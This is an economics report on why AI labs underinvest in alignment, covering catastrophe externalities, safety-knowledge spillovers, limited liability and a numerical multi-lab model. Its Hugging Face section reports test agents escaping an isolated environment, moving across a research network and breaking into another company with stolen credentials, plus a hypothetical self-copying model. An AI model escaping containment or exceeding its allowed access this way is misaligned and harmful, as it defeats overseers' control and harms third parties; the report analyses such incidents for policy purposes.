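# Two market failures behind underinvestment in AI alignment: uncounted catastrophe costs and safety knowledge that benefits rivals

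## Background: two reasons an AI lab may spend too little on alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, even once the systems are capable enough to do serious damage. Much of this work happens inside labs, the companies that develop frontier AI models, and each lab decides how much to spend on it. Economic theory gives two reasons to expect labs to spend too little. First, a lab bears only part of the harm if its systems cause a catastrophe. Second, when a lab learns something about making AI safe, some of the benefit goes to its rivals.

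In an example with invented numbers, researchers at one of four competing labs want $400 million to develop a method for catching models that deceive their testers. They expect the method to lower the chance of the lab's own systems causing a catastrophe from 2% to 1.98%. A catastrophe would wipe out the lab's entire value of $1 trillion, so the project would save its owners an average of 0.02% of $1 trillion, or $200 million. The lab turns the project down because it costs twice that much.

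The owners left out the catastrophe's cost to everyone else and the method's benefit to other labs. A catastrophe would cost the world as a whole $100 trillion, so lowering the lab's chance of causing one by 0.02 percentage points is worth $20 billion. The method would also spread to the other three labs, because researchers publish, talk and change jobs. If each of those labs gets half the benefit, its chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 2% to 1.99%, and the three reductions together are worth another $30 billion. The method is therefore worth $50 billion to the world, but the lab has refused, for sound business reasons, to spend $400 million on it.

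### Externalities, public goods and the social optimum

An externality is an effect of someone's decision on people who have no part in it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, gives the two textbook cases. A polluting factory considers its own costs but not its neighbours' health bills when deciding how much to produce, so it produces too much. A company that does research adds to knowledge that others build on, but it earns little from what they make with it, so it does too little research.

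The lab in the example has both problems. The catastrophe externality is the part of the expected loss from a catastrophe that the lab causing it does not bear. It consists of losses to the rest of the world (the outside part) and losses to other labs (the between-lab part). The knowledge spillover is the benefit that one lab's safety knowledge gives to others who do not pay for it. This pairing is well known in environmental economics, where *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) pairs pollution with innovation in the same way.

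Safety knowledge is close to what economists call a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the usual two conditions: one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can stop others from using the good. National defence meets both, as do scientific ideas that no patent protects. Safety knowledge always meets the first condition, since one lab can use a testing method without leaving less of it for another. It only partly meets the second, because a lab can keep its findings secret, at least for a while.

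People tend to free-ride on public goods. In the encyclopedia's example, two neighbours each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But each would come out 100 ahead if the other paid for everything, so neither pays and the station never gets built.

The marginal benefit of safety spending is the benefit from one more unit of it, which normally shrinks as total spending grows. The social optimum is the amount of spending at which the marginal benefit to everyone has fallen to the cost of the unit, and a lab spends "too little" when it spends less than this. A self-interested lab stops sooner, when the marginal benefit to the lab itself has fallen to that cost.

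### Care and safety knowledge

A lab can spend on safety in two ways. The first is care, meaning the precautions it applies to its own models, such as testing, monitoring or delaying a release. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains care using the example of driving, where it means how cautiously someone drives each mile, as opposed to how many miles they drive. The second is safety knowledge, meaning reusable findings on how to make AI systems safe, which other labs may also use.

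The catastrophe externality weakens a lab's incentive both to take precautions with its own models and to produce safety knowledge. A lab that would bear one hundredth of the damage from a catastrophe undervalues a month of extra testing just as it undervalues a new testing method. The knowledge spillover weakens only the incentive to produce knowledge, because a precaution such as holding back a risky model for three months protects people from that model without giving rivals anything to copy.

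A single project can involve both care and knowledge. When a lab tests its new model, running the tests is care, and the design of the tests is knowledge. Similarly, a lab that repairs its own system after an incident is taking care, and if it also writes up what went wrong, it produces knowledge that every other lab can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares shared reporting of AI incidents with the way competing aircraft makers pool their accident data.

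Some safety work is much less affected by either market failure, because customers pay for it. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to present fabricated claims as fact. A lab that solved it would win business. Trout therefore expects competition to address frequent, small failures but not rare catastrophic ones, where extra safety brings no reliable market advantage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an intermediate case, in which a company supplies a language model to other firms that build products on it. The supplier may underinvest in safety because it is not fully compensated for the surplus its investment creates. It could try to charge those firms more, since they are its customers, whereas rival labs and the general public pay it nothing for its safety work.

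### What the main reports say about the two failures

Evidence that labs underspend is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and argued from theory and from other industries, such as early commercial aviation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated what society ought to spend. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of the scenarios Jones tried, and the average over many simulations was above 8%. Jones concluded that underinvestment is very likely. Trout cited a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey measures opinion, and neither it nor Jones's calculation can separate the two causes of underspending.

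Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They list market failures as one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk, and include harms to third parties, competition that penalises cautious firms, and uncertainty over legal liability. Harm to third parties is a more general form of the catastrophe externality (their example is fake intimate imagery, where the victims bear the harm). They rightly say that it weakens the incentive to do research as well as the incentive to take other precautions. But they don't discuss findings that leak to rivals. The corresponding section of the 2025 edition had the same omission. It discussed competitive pressure first and only later likened AI harms to pollution and tobacco. A lab that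 paid in full for the harm it did would still have a reason to neglect research, because its findings would benefit rivals, but a reader of these passages would expect competition and haste to be the only reasons left.

The other report, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, Oxford, 2025), does include uncaptured benefits, but it doesn't distinguish between the two failures. Within one paragraph it argues that companies cannot fully capture the benefits of safety, that each may free-ride on the safety investments of others, and that the global reach of the potential harm makes this worse. Free-riding on a rival's safety investment could mean two things here. A lab might copy the rival's findings, which is the knowledge spillover. Or it might benefit because the rival is less likely to cause a disaster. This second benefit comes from the catastrophe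 externality, and it exists even when the rival has only been careful and there is nothing to copy.

Later in the report, Blomquist and colleagues come closer to separating the two market failures. They treat safety knowledge as a separate layer from the safety of the systems themselves and the institutions that govern them. They also warn that companies may cut back on safety research if others expect them to bear the cost and share the results. However, their layers distinguish kinds of public good without distinguishing the reasons labs provide too little of each.

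Trout separates the causes more clearly, with one section on judgment-proof firms (those with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause) and another on research spillovers. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and favours an insurance mandate, which is a reason for some caution about the article's remedies. The article's list of distortions is standard economics and does not depend on those remedies.

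### The running model

A small numerical model helps distinguish the two failures. It combines standard economic parts, but the combination does not come from a published paper, and the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

There are n labs. Lab i buys an amount xᵢ of safety research. The knowledge it can use, Kᵢ, is its own research plus a share β of everybody else's:

Kᵢ = xᵢ + β × (the sum of its rivals' research)

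Knowledge lowers the chance hᵢ that the lab's systems cause a catastrophe:

hᵢ = h₀ × exp(−Kᵢ)

The exponential means each unit of knowledge cuts the chance to about 37% of what it was before. Starting from 20%, one unit brings it to 7.4%, a second to 2.7% and a third to 1%, so each further unit removes less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same form. In its illustrative scenario, a year of safety research at the normal pace cuts the hazard to 36% of its previous level, so a unit of knowledge here is equivalent to roughly one year of that research.

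| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of labs | varies |
| xᵢ | safety research that lab i buys | the lab's choice |
| c | cost of one unit of research | $40 billion |
| β | spillover rate, the share of one lab's safety knowledge that each rival can use | 0 to 1 |
| Kᵢ | safety knowledge that lab i can use | depends on xᵢ, β and the rivals |
| h₀ | chance that a lab causes a catastrophe if it has no safety knowledge | 20% |
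| hᵢ | the same chance, given the knowledge it has | depends on Kᵢ |
| D | total loss, what a catastrophe costs everyone, labs included | $100 trillion |
| V | value of all the labs together | $4 trillion |
| L | stake, what a catastrophe costs one lab | V/n |

The total loss of $100 trillion is low for the events that worry people most. Jones puts the value of a life in US policymaking at around $10 million, so $100 trillion corresponds to ten million deaths, and human extinction would be far worse.

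The lab described at the start has n = 4, β = ½ and a project of one hundredth of a unit. Care is spending that protects only the lab that pays for it, so the model represents it with β = 0 instead of a separate symbol.

A lab may lose its stake only when its own system fails (own-accident harm), or it may lose it whichever lab is at fault (a shared catastrophe). This report leaves open which is true, because the answer can change whether a lab funds a project. The opening example assumed own-accident harm. Under a shared catastrophe, the lab would also gain $300 million from its rivals' lower risk. This would raise the project's value to the lab from $200 million to $500 million, and the lab would have funded it.

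The model has several limits. It calculates the overall risk by adding up each lab's chance of causing a catastrophe. This is nearly exact for two labs at 1% each, where the sum is 2% and the exact figure, if the risks are independent, is 1.99%. But for four labs at 20% each, the sum is 80% and the exact figure is 59%, so the totals are unreliable until research has made each lab's chance small. The model also assumes that all labs are alike, that each decides once, and that none can use a safety improvement to move faster. It leaves out the race for a prize that goes to whoever develops the technology first, which is separate from both market failures. It also assumes that enough spending on research can bring the risk as close to zero as desired, whereas Jones assumes in the baseline case that half of the risk can't be removed by any amount of spending.

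### The gap and the level of risk

The gap is the social benefit of one more unit of safety spending divided by the benefit the lab counts. A gap of 1 means there is no market failure. For the project described at the start, the gap was $50 billion divided by $200 million, or 250. The level of risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens, and either the gap or the risk can change without the other.

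The simplest case is a single lab, which has no rivals to benefit from its research. Its stake is the whole $4 trillion. A small addition to research reduces risk in proportion to the risk that remains, so the marginal benefit of a unit is the remaining chance of catastrophe times the loss. The lab keeps buying research until the marginal benefit to itself falls to the $40 billion that a unit costs. This happens at a 1% chance of catastrophe, after about 3 units and $120 billion. If the lab counted the total loss of $100 trillion, it would stop at a 0.04% chance, after about 6.2 units and $249 billion.

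The gap here is 100 divided by 4, or 25. The lab still spends about half of what it should, rather than a twenty-fifth, because later units of spending reduce the risk so little. The remaining risk is 25 times the optimal level.

If research cost only $20 billion a unit, the lab would buy more and stop when the chance of catastrophe reached 0.5%. The risk would be halved, but the gap would still be 25. If, following Jones, we assume that research cannot remove half of the original 20% risk, the lab would stop at a much higher 11%. The gap would again be 25, because the risk that nobody can remove doesn't affect the marginal benefit of research to the lab or to society. If instead the total loss doubled to $200 trillion and the lab's stake stayed the same, the gap would double to 50. The chance of catastrophe would stay at 1%, since the lab would have no new reason to spend.

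## Why a lab does not bear the full cost of a catastrophe

A lab with no rivals would still spend too little on safety, because its owners cannot lose more than the lab is worth. In the running model with a single lab, the knowledge it can use is simply its own research, x. The owners want the lowest possible total of research costs and expected losses:

total = c·x + L·h₀·exp(−x)

The total is lowest when the marginal benefit of research to the lab equals its cost. With h as the chance of catastrophe that remains, this means

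L·h = c

If the lab had to count everyone's losses, D would replace L and the lab would continue until D·h = c.

These two conditions give the 1% and 0.04% found earlier, which differ by a factor of 25, equal to D/L. The missing research would cost $129 billion and cut the world's expected loss from $1 trillion to $40 billion, a net gain of $831 billion.

The lab therefore buys x = ln(L·h₀/c) units of research. Each time its stake doubles, it spends about $28 billion more on research, which halves the risk. A lab with a stake below $200 billion buys no research, because even at a 20% chance of catastrophe, a unit would save the lab's owners less than the $40 billion it costs.

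The lab's own stake matters this much because little else forces it to spend on safety. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. The model sets the stake equal to the lab's whole market value, which can be too high or too low depending on the catastrophe.

### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

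Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a company worth $4 trillion does $100 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most $4 trillion, and the owners are no worse off than if the damage had been $5 trillion. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that under strict liability, where a firm must pay for any harm it causes, a firm whose assets are too small to cover the harm takes only as much care as it would if the harm were equal to its assets.

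Under a negligence rule, by contrast, a firm that meets the legal standard of care owes nothing. Shavell showed that such a rule can induce proper care even from a firm that could not pay for all the harm, provided its assets are large enough. In the running model, if the law requires a lab to reduce its risk to 0.04% and the lab's only reason to comply is to avoid damages, complying costs $249 billion. Ignoring the law costs $120 billion in research plus a 1% chance of losing $4 trillion, for an expected total of $160 billion, so the lab ignores it. Complying would be cheaper only for a lab with more than about $37 trillion in assets.

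Limited assets can also make precautions cheaper for a firm's owners. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, observed that if a firm goes bankrupt, its victims would have collected the money it spent on precautions, so the owners effectively get a discount on that spending. Trout relays Shavell's reply that this hardly matters for rare disasters. At a 1% chance of catastrophe the discount is about 1%, so a $40 billion unit of research effectively costs the owners $39.6 billion.

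Courts can sometimes hold the people who run a company personally liable. In a June 2026 lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General asked the court to do this to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Personal liability might make executives more careful, but no private fortune could cover more than a small share of $100 trillion.

Evidence from other industries suggests that firms respond to these incentives. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace carcinogens, where lawsuits may come decades after the exposure. A large company can move the dangerous work to a small one, which may have paid out its profits and closed by the time anyone falls ill. They compared industries with different levels of hazard and estimated that attempts to escape liability had raised the number of small corporations in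 the US by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. This finding concerns how firms organise themselves and is only indirect evidence of how careful they are. Hazardous industries may also have had other reasons to contract out work.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) provides more direct evidence on safety. In the early 2000s Texas began to require oil and gas producers to carry a bond, a form of insurance that the state could draw on if they abandoned their wells. Boomhower used state records to follow producers through the change. About 5% of them left the market immediately, mostly small firms with poor environmental records. Among the rest, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% carried on as before. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater contamination, improved sharply. Theory predicts this pattern if small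 producers had been counting on bankruptcy to spare them the clean-up costs and large producers had always expected to pay.

Trout tested whether AI labs resemble the large producers by asking which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and would survive easily. Start-ups such as Mistral, then valued at about $6 billion, would probably go bankrupt and leave their victims only partly compensated. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and thought that Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not the industry's main problem. Trout works in AI insurance, but this conclusion does not look self-serving because it weakens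 the standard argument for the mandate that Trout favours.

The company figures date from 2025, and some are badly out of date. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A $20 billion bill would have been a third of Anthropic's value when Trout wrote, but is now about 1%. At least one of Trout's doubtful cases now belongs with the largest companies.

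But $20 billion is only one five-thousandth of the total loss in the running model. Anthropic could not pay for even 2% of a $100 trillion catastrophe, and after causing one it could hardly sell its shares at the old price. What matters is how a firm's assets compare with the harm it might do. A trillion-dollar lab is like a large Texas producer if it causes a data breach, but like one of the smallest if it causes a pandemic, because its assets would cover only part of the harm.

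### Untraceable harm and government rescue

A lab's ability to pay makes no difference if nobody can show that it did the damage. Trout gives the example of harm from many AI agents interacting, where it would be hard to prove that any one developer was the cause. Suppose victims can identify the responsible lab only half the time, and it otherwise loses nothing. Its average stake falls from $4 trillion to $2 trillion. The lab then stops its research at a 2% chance of catastrophe instead of 1%, and the gap doubles to 50.

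A lab may also expect the government to rescue it after a disaster. Economists call the resulting loss of caution charity hazard. It arises only if the disaster is large enough to force the government to act and the government thinks the country cannot do without the industry. Trout thinks the dangers that experts warn about are large enough, and that US administrations of both parties increasingly regard AI as critical to the economy and national security. If owners expected a rescue to preserve a quarter of their company's value, the stake in the model would fall to $3 trillion and the lab would stop at a 1.3% chance of catastrophe.

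The state may also help a company in less visible ways than a bailout, such as paying for emergency services and victim relief or giving the company favourable loans and contracts. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, but Trout's brief look at the case suggests that they received little lasting charity. A disaster could also turn the government against the industry, and a lab that expects new restrictions has less reason to count on a rescue. It is unclear whether rescue or restriction is more likely after an AI catastrophe, so charity hazard seems a weaker reason for underspending than limited liability, which applies either way.

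### Customers, third parties and future profits

Even without a lawsuit, owners can lose money if customers leave. How much this helps depends on who gets hurt. Trout distinguishes product accidents, which hurt a firm's own customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt third parties. Product accidents include a person being harmed by a chatbot's bad advice and a business having to shut down because an AI coding agent put a bug in its systems. A model reproducing a stranger's copyrighted work is a non-product accident.

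If customers know that a product will do them $10 of harm on average, they will pay $10 less for it. The seller would then rather spend $6 to fix the fault, even if no court intervenes. In some theoretical models that Trout reviews, firms with very similar products even take too much care, because a small safety advantage wins so many customers from rivals.

This works only if customers can see the danger. Trout thinks they can usually judge a chatbot's everyday reliability, but that businesses find it very hard to judge what could go wrong when they build a complex AI system into their operations. Trout also mentions chatbots that gradually reinforced users' delusions. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to users, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The states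 allege that ChatGPT hurts children and gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. If the allegations are true, market pressure has failed to protect even some customers.

Market pressure is even weaker for catastrophes. Many of the victims might well be customers of the lab that caused the catastrophe, but switching to a more careful lab would not have protected them, because the reckless lab would have endangered them just as much. Each customer therefore has little selfish reason to pay extra for protection against catastrophes, and in this respect customers are in the same position as third parties.

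Bankruptcy costs owners more than the company's current assets, because they also lose the profits it would have made later. Evans and Gilpatric (2017), in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress*, call this the survival motive. Suppose the single lab has $400 billion in current assets and the other $3.6 trillion of its value consists of expected profits. If its owners considered only current assets, they would stop buying research once the chance of catastrophe fell to 10%. If they also counted future profits, they would continue until it fell to 1%. The running model's $4 trillion figure is the lab's market value, which already includes expected profits, so the survival motive should not be added to it again.

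A company's desire to survive can make it too careful about smaller accidents. A start-up worth $60 billion might go bankrupt if it owed $20 billion, because it could not raise the cash. Its owners would then lose $60 billion over an accident that did $20 billion of harm. Society does not lose the other $40 billion if creditors take over a working business, so the owners' incentive to prevent the accident is three times as large as it should be. But this happens only when a company is worth more than the harm it might do, and no lab is worth enough for this to apply to a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of harm.

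The survival motive can also reduce care. Evans and Gilpatric distinguish between bankruptcy caused by liability and by poor profits. A firm that mainly fears poor profits will spend less on precautions, and may take even less care than limited assets alone would lead it to take. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position, because falling behind competitors is a more immediate threat to them than a rare disaster. If the owners of the lab in the model see only a 50% chance that it will still be in business when a catastrophe might happen, they have half as much to lose on average and will accept twice the risk.

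Some evidence suggests that financial trouble makes firms less safe. Trout cites studies of airlines and of workplace injuries in which firms with low operating margins had worse safety records. These studies cannot isolate the survival motive, because a firm with little money may want precautions but be unable to afford them.

### Extinction and fear for one's own life

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or pay. The threat of damages therefore cannot deter a lab from causing human extinction, and no insurer could cover it. Trout points out that measures against smaller catastrophes may also make extinction less likely, so liability could still help indirectly. It would help more if the smaller catastrophes and extinction had similar causes. Better password security, for example, might prevent a costly cyberattack but do nothing about an AI system that has learned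 to deceive its developers.

The loss would also be far larger than the $100 trillion in the running model. At the $10 million per life used earlier, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80,000 trillion, before counting any future generations. A lab that stands to lose $4 trillion still stops reducing the risk at 1%, which is now 20,000 times the social optimum of about one in two million. Nobody could measure a risk that small, so the figure is useful only for comparison.

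The lab's owners and staff would die too, which gives them a reason for caution besides legal liability and lost customers. One way to count this is to add the value of their lives to the lab's stake. If the lab has 10,000 employees and each life is valued at $10 million, the stake rises by $100 billion from $4 trillion. The lab would then stop at a 0.98% chance of catastrophe instead of 1%.

That may understate the argument, because the people who run labs are often very rich and might pay a great deal to stay alive. If a founder with $400 billion would pay $40 billion to avoid a 1% chance of death, that founder values being alive at $4 trillion, as much as the whole company. (Trout gives Elon Musk's fortune in 2025 as $374 billion.) Adding that $4 trillion to the stake halves the risk to 0.5%.

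The founder may also be spending mostly other people's money. If they control the lab but own only 5% of it, each $40 billion unit of research costs them $2 billion. An extinction would cost them their 5% of the company, worth $200 billion, plus their own life, valued at $4 trillion. It then makes sense for them to keep funding research until the chance of extinction is about 0.05%.

| What the person in charge counts | Chance of extinction at which research stops | Gap |
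|---|---|---|
| The company only | 1% | 20,000 |
| The company and 10,000 employees' lives at $10 million each | 0.98% | 19,500 |
| The company and the founder's own life at $4 trillion | 0.5% | 10,000 |
| The founder's own life and a 5% share of the company, with other investors paying 95% of the cost | 0.05% | 950 |

The gap in the last row compares benefits per dollar that the founder personally pays. The founder's fear for their own life reduces the risk twentyfold compared with the first row, but a gap of 950 remains because the founder counts only one of the world's eight billion lives.

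Fear of death is a much weaker deterrent against catastrophes that most people survive. A loss of $100 trillion corresponds to ten million deaths, or about one person in 800. If the founder is as likely to die as anyone else, a life worth $4 trillion adds only $5 billion to the founder's expected loss from such a catastrophe.

Founders' incentives also depend on how large they believe the danger is. If the founder in the last row thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, research would stop when the true chance of extinction was still about 0.5%. Trout argues that start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and that whoever is willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is likely to underestimate the risk most.

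Underestimating the risk is only part of the explanation. Trout cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of AI causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Anthropic has still continued to build more capable systems. Trout's explanation is that the heads of the labs think whoever wins the race will decide humanity's future. If they do believe this, they may also see falling behind as a danger to themselves and everyone else, so fear could make them hurry.

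### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2025 Trout gave an example of an accident that would be catastrophic for third parties: a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing experimental AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw and moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they found one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, partly by using stolen credentials.

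The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI was not selling these agents to Hugging Face, so Hugging Face had no price at which it could accept or refuse the risk.

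Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. A few days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, described the talks as good. In *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, Novak (2026) interpreted Delangue's remarks as a hint that Hugging Face was too small to fight a frontier lab in court.

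OpenAI could have paid what Hugging Face wanted. Investors had valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, three thousand times that amount. But for a harm of this size, the victim may be unable to make the lab pay. A small company has to consider the cost of a long case against a much richer opponent, which it may also need as a business partner. After a catastrophe, many people would be willing to sue, but the lab could not pay them.

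On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding answers from the company. In September an AI safety group sued to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit meritless. A court order to stop would protect future victims if OpenAI obeyed it, but it would not make the company pay for the harm it had already done.

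California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, goes further. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It seeks civil penalties and an order that OpenAI change its practices. According to Boone, it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state considers dangerous. The state argues in its complaint that people and organisations who rely on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It is describing the catastrophe externality in legal terms, although the harm so far falls far short of a catastrophe.

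OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major lab had identified. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards since the break-in and published detailed reports about it. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Even if other labs have the same problem, each still has too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders.

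California argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the public in general. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When an incident hurts nobody, nobody can claim compensation, even if it could easily have ended in disaster. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on a victim coming forward, so the state can act on the danger before there is a loss too large for any company to pay.

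Taking away the profits also avoids having to put a price on a disaster that has not happened. In the running model, the single lab saves $129 billion by stopping its research too early. If a court always discovered this and took the money back, the lab would gain nothing. If the court discovered it only half the time, the lab would still gain $64 billion on average. California would therefore need to know how often labs skimp on safety, and its figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to provide details about the full set of incidents.

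## How the catastrophe externality changes as developers are added

The single lab in the running model had a $4 trillion market to itself. If four equal labs share that market, each has a $1 trillion stake. A catastrophe still costs the world $100 trillion, so the loss that the responsible lab leaves out of its decision rises only slightly, from $96 trillion to $99 trillion. But each lab's stake, which determines how much safety it buys, is only a quarter of the single lab's.

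### The outside part and the between-lab part

With one lab, the catastrophe externality is the uncounted $96 trillion loss borne by the rest of the world. Adding three more labs leaves this outside part unchanged but creates a between-lab part of $3 trillion, because the three other labs lose $1 trillion each.

This split assumes that every lab loses its stake in a catastrophe. That could happen even if the other labs' staff and computers were unharmed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) suggests that a disaster might lead to a complete ban on the technology. If only the lab at fault loses its stake, people outside the industry bear the whole $99 trillion, and rivals may even gain by taking over the lab's customers. The lab at fault counts $1 trillion in both cases.

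The gap for care is D/L, which has risen from 25 to 100. It is the product of two ratios:

D/L = (V/L) × (D/V) = 4 × 25

V/L is the labs' combined loss divided by one lab's loss, so it equals the number of labs. D/V is the world's loss divided by the labs' combined loss, and it stays at 25 as long as the labs are worth $4 trillion in total. Losses to other labs make up only 3% of the uncounted loss, but they account for the entire increase in the gap as labs are added.

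### Diluted stakes

As before, each lab buys research until L·h = c. With a stake of $1 trillion, it stops buying when its chance of causing a catastrophe is 4%. The spillover rate β is zero here, so each lab's spending makes only its own systems safer. Four labs at 4% each give a total risk of 16%, compared with 1% for the single lab, because there are four times as many possible sources of a catastrophe and each is four times as risky.

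| Labs | Stake of each lab | Between-lab part | Gap | Chance for each lab | Total risk | Total risk if each stake stayed at $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 trillion | $0 | 25 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $2 trillion | 50 | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | $1.33 trillion | $2.67 trillion | 75 | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| 4 | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | 100 | 4% | 16% | 4% |

Total risk is n·c/L, or n²·c/V. Doubling the number of labs therefore quadruples it, until the risks become too large to add up. (For four labs at 4%, the exact figure is 15%.)

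Total safety spending also rises, from $120 billion with a single lab to $258 billion with four, or about $64 billion each. Total risk is still sixteen times as high, because there are now four sets of systems to make safe and each lab stops spending too early. If every lab counted the total loss, the four would together spend nearly $1 trillion, and total risk would be 0.16%.

The last column of the table shows what happens if new labs don't dilute anyone's stake. The clearest example of such a stake is a founder's own life, which is worth as much to the founder with three rivals as with none. If each of the four labs has someone in charge who would lose the equivalent of $4 trillion, each lab stops at 1% risk and total risk rises only to 4%. This applies only to catastrophes that kill nearly everyone. In others, the relevant stake is the company's diluted value.

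Most stakes probably lie between these cases. The founder with no rivals who counted the whole company and their own life stopped at a 0.5% chance of extinction. With four labs, each founder's stake is $5 trillion ($1 trillion for the company and $4 trillion for their life) and each stops at 0.8%, for a total of 3.2%. The risk rises about sixfold, compared with sixteenfold when founders count only their companies' value.

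The value of the whole market may change too. Each lab's stake shrinks more slowly than the table assumes if new labs find new customers, and faster if they start a price war. If the combined value of four labs fell to $2 trillion, each would stop at 8%, and the gap would be 200.

### When another lab may cause the catastrophe anyway

Rivals' risks affect each lab, because a lab can pay for safety and still lose everything in a shared catastrophe caused by another lab's mistake. So far each lab has decided without taking those risks into account.

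Kunreuther and Heal (2002) analysed this problem in *Interdependent Security*, using the example of airlines that can screen their passengers' luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own bags may still load an unscreened one from another carrier. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that was checked in at Malta and went through Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

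In their numerical example, an airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own luggage, so screening is worth 200 and costs 185. Screening therefore pays if the only other airline also screens. If the other airline doesn't, there is a 10% chance that one of its bags will destroy the first airline's plane anyway. Screening achieves nothing in those cases, so its value falls to 180 and it no longer pays. As a result, either both airlines screen or neither does. Both would be better off if both screened, but neither wants to screen alone.

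How much adding participants worsens the problem depends on the kind of damage. A bomb explodes only once, so adding airlines does not multiply the danger to each one. With ten airlines in the same example, screening is still worth about 181 to an airline when none of the others does it. But a computer virus can spread from one unprotected machine to every other machine on the network. With ten computers and the same probabilities, protection is worth only 77 to an owner when no other computer is protected, and that value falls towards zero as the network grows. A shared AI catastrophe resembles the virus, because each additional careless lab threatens all the others.

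The same effect appears in the running model when the labs' risks are combined as independent probabilities instead of simply added. If three rivals each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is an 88% chance that none of them does. In the other 12% of cases, the fourth lab loses its stake however careful it has been, so its care is worth 12% less. When all four labs take this into account, each stops reducing its risk at 4.6% instead of 4%, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 15% to 17%.

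The effect becomes severe with more labs. Six labs would each stop buying research when their own risk of causing a catastrophe reached about 10%, giving a 48% chance of catastrophe overall. Seven labs would buy no research. If the other six each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 26% chance that none of them does, and research is worth $30 billion a unit to the seventh lab, less than the $40 billion it costs. All seven therefore stay at 20%, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 79%. If they had ignored each other's risks, each would have stopped at 7%, and the overall chance would have been 40%.

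The collapse at seven labs depends on the invented numbers, and it would not happen if each lab lost its stake only through its own accidents. Recklessness at other labs doesn't change the gap, because it reduces the value of one lab's care to the world and to that lab in the same proportion.

Real labs differ in size and in how dangerous their systems are. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extended the analysis to participants who differ from one another and face an event that can happen only once. They found conditions for tipping, in which a few participants' decision to invest leads the others to invest too.

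### The race for first place

Competition also gives labs a reason to hurry that would remain even if each lab had to pay for all the harm it caused. If the first lab to develop a technology wins most of the profits, each lab gains by getting ahead of the others. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, since some lab will win those profits however fast they all work.

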